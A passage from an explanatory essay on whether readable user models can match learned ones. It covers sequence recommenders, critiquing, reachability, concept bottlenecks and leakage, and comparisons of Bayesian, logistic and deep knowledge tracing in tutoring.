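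If a teacher knows that a pupil's brother helped with one answer, the neural network has no mastery estimate for her to reset. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* observes that nobody can determine a pupil's level of mastery from the hidden state. The predicted chances of success are readable, and *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) describes using them to pick the skill whose practice would most improve a pupil's predicted results overall. But overwriting one of those predictions would not change the hidden state that produced it. The teacher's best option is to delete the assisted answer and rerun the network on the remaining answers. That would remove the deleted answer's influence completely, but it would not let her add what she knows about the pupil.

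### Recommenders trained on long histories

For years, large commercial recommenders combined learned vectors with thousands of features that engineers designed by hand. A typical feature is the share of recommended items on a given topic that a user has clicked. Ruth could understand "clicked on 40% of the horror films we showed her" if the service let her see it.

Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta (2024) dropped these numerical features in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* and turned each user's history into one long sequence of items and actions, such as a video, a like, another video and a skip. The model learns to predict the user's next action when it ranks items, and the next item the user will respond well to when it searches for candidates. Counts and click rates only summarise this sequence, so a large enough model should be able to compute any summary it needs.

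The HSTU network is a variant of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A standard transformer scales its weights on past events so that they add up to one, which makes it hard to distinguish a user who watched one horror film from a user who watched ten. HSTU omits this step because the number of related events indicates how strong a preference is.

In live tests of ranking, the new model improved the main measure of engagement by 12.4% and the main measure of consumption by 4.4% over the production system. For the search step, the researchers also measured how often the right item appeared among the top 100:

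| Model | Hit rate in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Production system with hand-made features | 29.0% |
| Production system limited to the new model's inputs | 28.3% |
| New model using only the content of items | 11.6% |
| New model | 36.9% |

The gap between 11.6% and 36.9% is striking evidence for learned models. It suggests that descriptions of items leave out much of what predicts people's choices. However, both versions of the new model are learned, so the comparison does not measure how much accuracy is lost by making a user model readable. A readable profile can also list the particular films someone loved, which preserves some of the information that descriptions leave out.

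The older system's hit rate fell slightly without hand-made features. Zhai and colleagues add that systems with such features might beat the new model when there is little computing power. The older systems stopped improving as they grew, but the new model kept getting better. According to the researchers' fitted curve, ten times as much training computation adds about 4.5 percentage points to the hit rate.

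Later systems have extended these gains. Ding, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, replaced HSTU on a Meta video platform with a successor that uses histories of about 16,000 events. In month-long live tests, the successor raised consumption by 4.11% and various kinds of engagement by 2% to 8%. At LinkedIn, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TransX Technical Report*, improved the click-through rate by 6.02% and conversions by 4.45%. Both systems replaced learned sequence models, so the results show that learned models are still improving, but they don't measure how far ahead of readable models they are.

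Making these models bigger does not always help. Xu and colleagues found that adding layers to the part that processes the history stopped helping beyond a moderate depth. *From Language to Behavior* (2026) reports that longer histories, up to 16,000 tokens, continued to improve predictions, but that adding more layers of a generic design soon brought diminishing returns. These models also still involve human design. *Beyond the Flat Sequence* (2026) describes MTGR, a follow-up to HSTU that makes better use of traditional features combining user and item information, and argues for building explicit structure into the history.

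Sequence models also make it more plausible that a learned user model can correct itself. HSTU accounts for the time between events, and *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) uses it for music partly because listeners' habits drift. LinkedIn's system updates its stored summary of a member's history when new behaviour arrives, without retraining the whole model. A model trained on millions of accounts might even learn, without anyone writing a rule about housemates, that a sudden fortnight of horror followed by a return to drama usually means very little. But Ruth could not tell whether the model had learned this, and her recommendations would look much the same if it had only discounted old viewings.

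### Critiquing

Users can also correct a vector by commenting on the recommendations it produces. In a critiquing system, the user responds to a recommendation with a phrase such as "less violent", and the system translates the phrase into a direction in the vector space. A simple way to find this direction is to subtract the average vector of films that people have labelled violent from the average vector of films they have not. The system then moves the user's vector in that direction.

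The three-number vectors from Ruth's original account show why this can work better than changing a single number. Her vector was (0.6, −0.3, 0.5), the horror film's was (0.4, 0.2, 0.8) and the science fiction film's was (0.7, −0.1, 0.6). Setting her third number to zero lowered both films' scores. Suppose she asks for "less horror", and that these two films represent the averages of horror and other films. The direction for horror is the horror film's vector minus the science fiction film's, or (−0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Subtracting that from Ruth's vector gives (0.9, −0.6, 0.3), which lowers the horror film's score from 0.58 to 0.48 and raises the science fiction film's from 0.75 to 0.87.

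The correction can still have side effects. A character drama with the vector (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) would drop from 0.47 to 0.30, a bigger fall than the horror film's, because its vector happens to point in a similar direction. Ruth would not know why it had disappeared. The least-squares formula also uses only ratings, so the correction will be lost the next time the service recalculates her vector, unless the service has stored her request separately.

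The system also has to distinguish requests for more from requests for less. The embedding ranker that Zhou and colleagues tested handled requests for more of a topic at least as well as the language model did, but it treated requests for less as requests for more. A critiquing system can avoid this error by handling "less" separately from "violent", for instance with one button for "more" and another for "less".

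### Reachability

Critiquing lets users steer recommendations, while reachability measures how much they could change what is recommended by changing their ratings. Dean and colleagues call a film reachable for a user if some permitted change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. The permitted changes depend on the service, which might let users edit old ratings or only rate the films it shows them next.

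Each film's vector can be treated as a point. The convex hull of these points is the shape inside a skin stretched tightly around all of them. If a system recommends only the film with the highest score, it can recommend a film only if that film's point is a corner of the hull.

In the two-axis example, suppose the catalogue contains a horror film at (1, 0), a comedy at (0, 1) and a horror-comedy at (0.5, 0.5). The horror-comedy lies halfway between the other two, so its score is always the average of theirs. While the other two remain unwatched, it can at best tie for first place, whatever ratings the user gives, even if they love both genres.

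A film can be available to some users but out of reach for Ruth. Dean and colleagues prove that she can reach every available film if she controls at least as many ratings as there are numbers in a vector, those ratings cover sufficiently different films, and she can set them to any value, however extreme. With 100 numbers per vector, this guarantee would require her to control at least 100 ratings, whereas in a symbolic model she could change one entry.

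Dean and colleagues tested these ideas on 10 million ratings of 10,681 films, using vectors of 16 to 512 numbers. Their quick test can miss available films, so its results are minimums. For users who had seen fewer than 100 films, they found about 60% of the catalogue available in the smallest model and about 99% in the two largest. Films that failed the test tended to have fewer and lower ratings. Larger models gave more control to users who could edit a long history, while smaller ones gave more to users who could only react to five new films. A more complex model can therefore offer users more choice but require more work from them.

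Many services add some randomness to their recommendations. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended the idea of reachability to this case. If a film has score s, the system recommends it with probability proportional to e^(βs), where a higher β means less randomness. A film's maximum reachability is the highest probability of being recommended that the user could give it through permitted changes.

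Suppose Ruth's account offers one horror film with a score of 0.90 and one comedy with a score of 0.50, and that β is 2. The comedy has a 31% chance of being recommended. If Ruth can dislike up to nine further horror films, she can at best bring horror down to zero, which raises the comedy's chance to 73%. Her actions can therefore multiply its chance by about 2.4, a ratio that Curmei and colleagues call the lift.

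They compared matrix factorisation with a neighbourhood model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar items. On a million film ratings, matrix factorisation was more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.716 against 0.756, and it also gave users more lift on average. In the neighbourhood model, rating the films it was about to recommend had little effect, because those films were all similar to one another. The neighbourhood model also favoured highly rated films whatever users did, whereas users could overcome much of this bias with matrix factorisation.

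Curmei and colleagues also proved that making every film reachable need not reduce accuracy. Their method adds one number to each film's vector so that all the vectors have the same length, which makes every film a corner of the hull. The horror-comedy becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), and the other two films get a zero. Every user also gets a zero, so all current predictions stay the same. When Ruth rates more films, however, her zero will change, and the films' added numbers, which nobody fitted to behaviour, will start to affect her recommendations. The proof does not cover the accuracy of those later predictions.

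Reachability describes the best case, in which Ruth knows exactly which ratings to change, so it could be high even if she had no realistic chance of finding them. The geometric condition applies only to models that compute scores linearly from the user's ratings, as matrix factorisation does, which excludes the large sequence models now in use. Dean and colleagues point out that auditors can still test changes on a system whose workings they cannot see. Finding a change that works proves that a film is reachable for a user, but auditors cannot prove that a film is unreachable this way, however many changes they try.

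## The case that a model can be both readable and accurate

Some researchers think Ruth's film service doesn't have to choose between a list she can correct and a vector that predicts well. Some argue that a simple model predicts about as well as a complicated one for many problems. Others accept that the predictor may have to be complicated, but want to put a readable bottleneck in front of it.

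### Many models that fit equally well

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and called this conflict the Occam dilemma. In the same paper, he observed that a data set often has many quite different models with almost the same error, which he named the Rashomon effect.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to build interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she argues that this usually sacrifices little accuracy, because the Rashomon effect (many different models can fit the same data about equally well) removes the Occam dilemma (having to choose between simplicity and accuracy).

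*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is below some threshold. For example, if the best model is wrong 20% of the time, the set might include every model that is wrong up to 21% of the time. A few qualifying models may all be complicated, but if a huge variety qualifies, at least one is probably short enough to read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this can be proved, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains the geometry. If each model is a point, with similar models close together, and every complicated model has a simple one within some small fixed distance, then any ball of that radius inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. A set with room for many separate balls therefore contains many simple models.

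Rudin thinks that noise makes Rashomon sets large. When the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, complicated models do worse on new data, modellers switch to simpler ones, and many models perform about equally well. She learned this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, from data that included dispatchers' typed notes and records of electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and the power engineers could understand the simpler model. Their comments helped her team find problems in the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

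Her definition of a simple model is fairly broad, covering optimised decision trees and models with a separate curve for each variable, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. She suspects that Breiman saw a trade-off because he was comparing complex models with linear models and with trees that his 1984 software had not fully optimised. She also accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language, where there is little noise, since a photograph of a chair, for example, always contains a chair.

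Film choices are noisy, since Ruth might pick either a drama or science fiction on the same evening. But Rudin's argument also requires simple models to be nearly as accurate as complicated ones, and her evidence comes mainly from tables with named columns. A film service starts with long sequences of titles, and Meta's sequence model did far worse when it could use only the content of items. Tutoring looks more promising, because Khajah and colleagues' extended Bayesian model predicted about as well as a neural network.

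### When readability costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treated readability as a restriction on which models a learning algorithm may choose. The error of the chosen model then has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model the algorithm was allowed to choose. The estimation error is the extra error from having only limited data to find that model. Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. But with fewer models to choose from, the algorithm has fewer ways to be misled by chance, so the estimation error may fall. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that "almost any type of tradeoff" is possible, including no tradeoff or a gain in accuracy.

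Suppose a readable model predicts ratings from 5 named traits and a learned model uses 100 unnamed numbers. The traits leave out something that affects ratings, which adds 0.05 to the readable model's squared error however much data there is. In ordinary regression with noise of variance 1, estimating k numbers from n ratings adds roughly k/n to the squared error.

| Ratings available | Extra error, readable model | Extra error, learned model |
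|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 1,900 | 0.05 + 0.003 = 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 + 0.0005 = 0.0505 | 0.010 |

The readable model is more accurate than the alternative with 1,000 ratings, but much less accurate than the alternative with 10,000. A new tutoring program may well be in the first situation, while a large video platform is almost certainly in the second.

An accurate, readable model can also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules such as "(horror and short) or (drama and French) or (new and well reviewed)", where each of the three brackets can contain many conditions. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no efficient method can always learn a rule of this form from examples, even when one fits them perfectly. Efficient methods can learn an accurate rule in a different form, but it may be far too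 long to read. Rudin is more optimistic about the search in practice and reports that programs now find small, accurate decision trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Dziugaite and colleagues assume that someone can sort the models into readable and unreadable ones without looking at the training data, and that the algorithm picks whichever permitted model makes the fewest mistakes on those data. They assume nothing about how many good models there are, whereas Rudin's conclusion depends on there being many. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) identifies the deciding question, which is whether any of the accurate models is interpretable. If none is, there is a trade-off. This has to be checked case by case, and the answer could be different for a pupil's fractions than for Ruth's taste in films.

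However, Ruth may not need a fully readable model. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish between understanding the information a prediction uses and understanding how the prediction is calculated from it. Rudin wants both, but Ruth could correct "likes horror" without following the calculation, provided the service used nothing else about her.

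### Concept bottlenecks and text profiles

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to build a readable layer into a neural network. One part of their network, g, looks at a knee x-ray and estimates ten concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. Another part, f, grades the arthritis from those estimates alone:

prediction = f(g(x-ray))

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur value and f will recompute the grade.

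They compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits f using the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f using g's estimates. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the error in the final prediction plus a multiple of the error in the concepts. They also tried the method on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes, such as wing colour, as the concepts.

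| Training | Error in x-ray grade (root-mean-square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On x-rays, networks with the readable layer were no less accurate than the standard network and needed far fewer training images to do as well. On birds, they were somewhat less accurate. When the researchers simulated an expert by replacing some of the wrong concept values with the right ones, accuracy rose well above that of a standard network.

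The x-ray task suits this method unusually well, because radiologists use those same ten concepts to decide the grade. Nobody has a comparable list of the reasons people choose films.

Text can avoid this problem because it can mention almost anything. Radlinski and colleagues proposed two tasks: summarizing a person's tastes within a length limit, and ranking items from that summary alone. They illustrated this with an imaginary film fan whose ratings produce a summary that mentions prison films and a dislike of romantic comedies. The fan deletes the mention of prison films, makes an exception for "more refined" romantic comedies, and adds that they like Pixar films but have seen them all. The recommendations then change from films like *The Green Mile* to films like *Roman Holiday*.

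Radlinski and colleagues wanted recommendations that were good and that people could control, but they did not argue that such a system would have to recommend better than existing ones. Later researchers have built text bottlenecks, including language bottleneck models for students and the recommender in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*. That recommender was less accurate than the collaborative filtering models behind it.

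### What a profile can know

There is a limit to how accurate a strict bottleneck can be. Let H be a person's history, Z the profile that the service computes from it, and Y the person's next choice. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; H)

where I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality. Summarising a history can lose information about what the person will do next, but can't create any. A language model that writes the summary does contribute general knowledge about films, but an ideal predictor would have that knowledge too. The bottleneck can therefore at best tie with an ideal predictor that sees the whole history.

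Suppose that four histories are equally common:

| Last two films | Chance that the next is horror |
|---|---|
| Horror, then horror | 80% |
| Drama, then horror | 70% |
| Horror, then drama | 30% |
| Drama, then drama | 10% |

If the next film is always either horror or drama, the best strategy is to guess the genre of the last film, which is right 77.5% of the time. A profile that records only how many of the two films were horror doesn't separate the two middle rows, so its best guesses are right only 67.5% of the time. A profile that records whether the last film was horror matches the ideal predictor at 77.5%. But it doesn't separate an 80% chance from a 70% one, so it would do worse than the ideal predictor on a measure that scored the probabilities.

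Real predictors are not ideal, so with limited data a model with a bottleneck may still predict more accurately than a learned model that uses all the input, as in the regression example.

The inequality also stops applying once Ruth edits her profile, because Z then contains information that was never in her history. Radlinski and colleagues' film fan, for example, may have watched the Pixar films at a friend's house, where no service recorded the viewing.

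Suppose 100 accounts have identical histories, each showing nine horror films in the last fortnight. On 60 of them, the owner loves horror and will choose it next. On the other 40, a housemate watched the films and the owner will choose a drama. A predictor that uses only the history can't do better than guess horror every time, which will be right for 60 accounts. If 20 of the other 40 owners correct their profiles and the service follows the corrections, it will be right for 80.

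Edits can also mislead. If ten of the horror fans delete horror because they wish they watched less of it, but then keep watching it, the service will be right for only 70. A system designed only to predict would learn how much weight to give each kind of edit, and might ignore some of them. But Ruth wants the service to do what she asked. So even with perfect technology, the most accurate model of her behaviour might not be the most correctable one.

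A learned model could also benefit from these edits by taking them as an extra input. Readability is still useful because people need to know what the system got wrong before they can correct it.

### Leakage

A readable layer can also carry information not described by its labels, which researchers call leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained one network to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit was a four and the probability that it was a five. They trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. None of the images showed a four or a five, so the correct answer to both questions was always no, and the second network should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. The probabilities varied with how much each digit looked like a four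 or a five, so they carried a good deal of information about its shape.

In another of their experiments, the right answer depended on whether at least two of three independent conditions were true, but the readable layer had labels for only two. A model given only those two conditions could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained model scored 0.999, so the layer's two numbers must also have carried information about the third condition.

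In Ruth's profile, the difference between "likes horror: 0.83" and "likes horror: 0.84" might encode whether she watches films on Sundays, though she would read both entries as meaning the same thing. If she changed the number to 0.10, she would also erase the signal about Sundays, and her recommendations could change in ways she had not asked for. If a company trained the model that writes text profiles together with the model that uses them, the choice between "thoughtful" and "cerebral" could also encode information unrelated to what the words mean.

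In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute this to training, which rewards each part of the layer for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In principle, every part could encode the entire input. They add a penalty for any information in a part that the true value of its concept does not explain.

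A simpler remedy is to let the layer pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models of this kind leak little, but start out much less accurate and improve slowly when people correct only a few concepts. Some leakage is still possible. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

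Developers can at least test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about their images, so a model that relies on the labels' meaning should do no better than chance. The paper's new model passed, but an earlier type, which does not need people to label the concepts, leaked strongly.

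### Side channels

Leakage is usually accidental, but designers add side channels on purpose to supply what the readable layer leaves out. The user's history can then overrule an edit to the profile. Suppose a service scores each genre by weighting the profile at 0.3 and a learned summary of the history at 0.7. Horror scores 0.9 in both, and drama scores 0.5 in both. If Ruth sets horror to zero in her profile, its combined score falls from 0.90 to 0.63, which is still higher than drama's, so the service keeps recommending horror even though it accepted her correction.

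Debot and Marra measured this dependence by switching the side channel off and counting how many predictions stayed the same. They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, in some cases even when the readable concepts contained everything the task required. Penalising this reliance made the models respond more to corrections, and the loss of accuracy can be small. When they trained a simple model to judge whether celebrities in photographs looked young, the most accurate version with the penalty was right 84.75% of the time, against 84.94% without it.

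*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that models often need this extra information because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. With only 22 bird attributes, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers identified 73.3% and responded better to corrections. Some other models with extra information almost stopped responding to corrections. The successful model differed in its training, which rewarded it for predicting well after someone had corrected all of its concepts.

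Few users will correct every concept, though. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied corrections to a few concepts that leave the side channel unchanged. They proved that accurate corrections of this kind can make predictions worse by any amount, even in models that come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage.

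Suppose, for example, that a profiler usually overstates people's interest in horror by 0.3, and the side channel has learned to subtract 0.3. Tom's profile lists his interest as 0.9, and the system correctly treats it as 0.6. If Tom changes the entry to 0.6, which is true, the side channel still subtracts 0.3, and the system treats his interest as 0.3.

Verghese and colleagues corrected 50 bird attributes in many random orders. Even with the training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, predictions in 91.2% of those orders were at some point worse on average than with no corrections. Penalising such setbacks during training reduced the share to 51.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also cut the average size of the worst setback by about 93%.

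All these experiments used images, so they don't show how large the problem is in recommenders. But they suggest that when Ruth makes a correction, a service with a side channel should change more than the profile. It could also ignore the nine horror films when it computes the side channel.

### Scoring a correction fairly

Tests on held-out behaviour can penalise a successful correction, as the shared account example showed. Suppose the held-out part of Ruth's record contains eight horror films her housemate watched and two dramas Ruth watched. Before her edit, the service's top ten includes four of the horror films and one of the dramas, so Recall@10 is 0.5. After the edit, it includes both dramas and no horror, so Recall@10 falls to 0.2, even though it rises from 0.5 to 1 for the films Ruth chose herself.

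Separating the two viewers would not remove the bias. If Ruth had watched the horror films herself and then lost interest in the genre, horror would still be the right answer according to her old record. She also made the choices in that record while her recommendations came from the old profile, so the record may contain few films that only the corrected profile would have suggested.

Radlinski and colleagues propose judging an edit by whether it achieved what the user wanted, such as removing particular unwanted items or improving the recommendations as a whole. In a fair test, researchers would therefore ask Ruth what she wants to change before she sees any new recommendations. They would then check whether the horror is gone, whether the science fiction she likes is still there, and what she chooses from the new list over the following weeks. The edits have to come from real users. A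 language model wrote the edits tested in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, so no user could say whether the results matched what they had wanted.

People may also rate recommendations more highly simply because they have just edited their profile. To allow for this, researchers could delay the edit's effect for a random half of consenting users, without telling users which half they are in, and compare the two groups' ratings.

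A test should still take later behaviour into account. If Ruth asks for documentaries and then never watches one, the service has followed her request but has not predicted her choices. A single score would hide this difference, so the test should report the two results separately.

Corrections are easier to score in tutoring, where they can be compared with what the pupil can actually do. If a teacher lowers a pupil's estimated mastery of fractions because her brother helped with her homework, the correction will look wrong if he helps with later homework too. A short quiz taken alone would show whether the teacher was right.

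## How much accuracy symbolic models lose in tutoring systems

Researchers have been testing readable and learned models on the same pupils' answers for more than ten years, so tutoring offers unusually direct evidence on the practical version of the trade-off claim. Most of the large accuracy gap seen in the first big comparison has since disappeared. In that comparison, published in 2015, Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for deep knowledge tracing, a neural network, and 0.67 for Bayesian knowledge tracing, a readable model, on data from ASSISTments, an online maths tutor. Guessing scores 0.5, so the neural network appeared to beat chance by about twice as much.

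### Where the gap went

Khajah and colleagues ran the classic Bayesian model on the same data and got an AUC of 0.73. They suspected that Piech and colleagues had scored the two models differently. A researcher can compute one AUC over all the answers or average the AUCs for each skill. Pooling the answers tends to give a higher score, because a model also gets credit for predicting that some skills are harder than others.

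Suppose pupils get nine of ten questions right on an easy skill and three of ten on a hard one. A model that predicts 90% for every easy question and 30% for every hard one treats all pupils alike. Its AUC is 0.5 within each skill but 0.81 over all twenty answers. Piech and colleagues' published code pooled answers across skills for the neural network. Khajah and colleagues got an AUC close to 0.67 for the Bayesian model when they averaged over skills, although treating all the exercises as a single skill gave a similar score. They attributed almost a third of the reported gap to the difference between pooling and averaging.

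About half of the gap went away when they let the Bayesian model allow for forgetting, which raised its AUC to 0.83. The classic model assumes that pupils never lose a skill, so after a run of right answers it tends to treat mistakes as slips. The extension adds one number, F, the chance that a pupil who has mastered the skill loses it before the next question. The learning step then becomes:

L″ = L′(1 − F) + (1 − L′)t

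Suppose a pupil in the earlier fractions example gets five questions right and then three wrong. With the same settings, the chance of a correct next answer is still 83% in the classic model, but 32% when the forgetting rate F is 0.10. Questions on other skills also count as opportunities to forget, so the chance of forgetting is 10% between consecutive fractions questions but 27% if two decimals questions come in between. F therefore gives the model some information about the order of practice, and a teacher can interpret it as easily as the slip rate.

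Khajah and colleagues also gave each pupil an ability score, which lowers the slip rate and raises the guess rate for stronger pupils. The ability score also helped on ASSISTments, but combining it with forgetting worked no better than either change alone, which puzzled them. Finally, they used a program to group exercises that pupils seemed to learn together and treat each group as one skill. This helped most on data from simulated pupils whose exercises had no skill labels. On those data, the classic model scored 0.62 and the model with all three extensions scored 0.80.

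| Data | Extended Bayesian model | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments (school maths) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated pupils | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Statics (college engineering) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spanish (middle school) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On the engineering and Spanish data, the extensions added little, because the classic model was already nearly as good as the network.

Even the remaining gap of 0.03 on ASSISTments is doubtful. According to *Module 4*, a set of teaching notes on deep knowledge tracing, Xiong and colleagues reported in 2016 that Piech and colleagues had used the same data points for training and testing. Duplicate records may also have helped the network. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* that one version of the ASSISTments data repeats an answer for each skill the exercise requires. A network that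 processes a pupil's answers in order can use one copy to predict the next. The classic Bayesian model handles each skill separately, so it cannot do this. Khajah and colleagues took the 0.86 from the original paper and kept its split between training and test data, so their comparison does not remove these problems.

Khajah and colleagues acknowledged that the network had one clear advantage. Its developers did not have to analyse how pupils learn, whereas extending the Bayesian model meant finding each weakness and designing a remedy. The search for skills also made the Bayesian model harder to read. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019), in *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, object that such changes sacrifice estimates for expert-defined skills. A teacher knows what "adding fractions" means, but may not recognise a group of exercises that a program put together. Adding forgetting and ability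 scores to the model doesn't have this drawback.

### Which data favour which model

Logistic models are readable too, like Bayesian knowledge tracing. A logistic model adds up weighted features, such as the number of questions on a skill that a pupil has already got right and wrong, and converts the total into a chance of success. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (2020) compared Bayesian, logistic and deep knowledge tracing models on nine real-world data sets. Logistic models with well-chosen features did best on medium-sized data sets and on those with very many answers per pupil. Deep knowledge tracing did best on large data sets and where precise timing mattered. The Bayesian model was less accurate than both. Deep knowledge tracing's advantage on large data sets fits Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis, in which flexible models gain more from extra data.

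Choosing the features by hand takes expertise in statistics, the subject and how people learn. *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* uses a program to find them instead, and reports that the resulting models are more accurate and easier to explain than deep learning models.

Newer networks have improved only slightly on the original, deep knowledge tracing. *pyKT* (2022) tested ten deep models under the same conditions. AKT, one of the strongest, beat deep knowledge tracing by 0.009 on the engineering data, 0.001 on ASSISTments data from 2015 and 0.019 on a third data set. SAINT did worse than deep knowledge tracing on all three. A readable model that comes within 0.02 or 0.03 of deep knowledge tracing is therefore about as close to it as many of the networks are to one another.

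### Predicting a test outside the tutor

All these scores measure how well a model predicts a pupil's next answer inside the tutor. Teachers care more about what pupils can do without the tutor. Scruggs and colleagues used data from 598 sixth-graders who practised decimals in a tutoring program and then took a 43-question test. For each of four skills, they measured how closely each model's estimates of the pupils' knowledge correlated with the test scores.

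Deep knowledge tracing predicts success on particular problems but doesn't estimate mastery of a skill. To estimate a pupil's mastery of a skill, Scruggs and colleagues therefore averaged the model's predictions over all the problems on that skill that the pupil had tried. They did the same for DKVMN, a network with a separate memory for what the pupil has mastered, and for two readable models. The readable models were the classic Bayesian model and performance factors analysis, a logistic model that counts earlier successes and failures. For these two, they also tested the usual estimate, taken after the last problem.

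| Estimate | Ordering decimals | Number line | Completing a sequence | Adding decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing, averaged | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| DKVMN, averaged | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Performance factors, final | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Performance factors, averaged | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian, final | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian, averaged | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

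Scruggs and colleagues conclude that Bayesian knowledge tracing may soon stop being the main way to model pupils' knowledge. That seems fair for the classic version, but it doesn't apply to readable models in general. Averaged estimates from performance factors analysis did about as well as deep knowledge tracing on all four skills, although DKVMN was significantly better on two. How the researchers summarised the predictions often mattered more than whether a neural network had made them.

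Averaging may help because it preserves evidence that a pupil struggled. A pupil who fails six problems and then solves three can finish with a high estimate, yet remember little in the test. On three of the skills, nearly all the final estimates were also close to 0 or 1, so they barely distinguished between pupils. These extreme estimates can't be the whole explanation, since averaging also helped with ordering decimals, where no final estimate was so extreme. The study covers only one tutor and one test, but *Module 4* reports that averages also beat the Bayesian model's skill estimates in a 2023 follow-up.

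Combining symbolic and learned models can also work well. *Predicting Students' Future Success* combines a readable model of pupils' ability with a network that processes their clicks. The combination came third on the private leaderboard of a 2023 contest to predict answers in a post-test.

An averaged estimate is easy to read, but overwriting it does not correct the model, and neither does overwriting the network's individual predictions. In the Bayesian model, the teacher can still reset the final mastery estimate. The estimate that best predicts the test is therefore not always one that a teacher can usefully edit.

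### Language models as knowledge tracers

General-purpose language models can process the wording of a question, which most tracing models ignore, and this could help them predict students' answers. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, trained three small specialised networks on the answers of 12,800 students at an online learning platform. They then compared how well these networks and several language models predicted 40 answers from each of up to 1,600 other students.

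| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Best specialised network | 72.8% |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8% |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned on students' answers | 71.0% |
| Always predicting a right answer | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% |

For 100,000 students a year, the specialised networks would cost less than $2 to run, and the language models between about $1,200 and $25,000.

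The comparison is weak evidence about the best language models of late 2026, because the study tested small, already dated models that had to answer "yes" or "no" without working through the evidence first. Fine-tuning also closed most of the gap for a model with only a billion parameters. The best-performing models were neural networks too, so the result shows the value of training on students' answers rather than the value of readability.

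A language model's estimates can also be unstable. Hooshyar and colleagues compared deep knowledge tracing with Llama 3 8B on ASSISTments data. Deep knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.83, while Llama had 0.69 without fine-tuning and 0.77 with it. They also measured how far each estimate moved between attempts at the same skill, and how often it moved in the wrong direction, such as down after a correct answer.

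| Model | Average change | Moves in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.11 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.29 | 45% |

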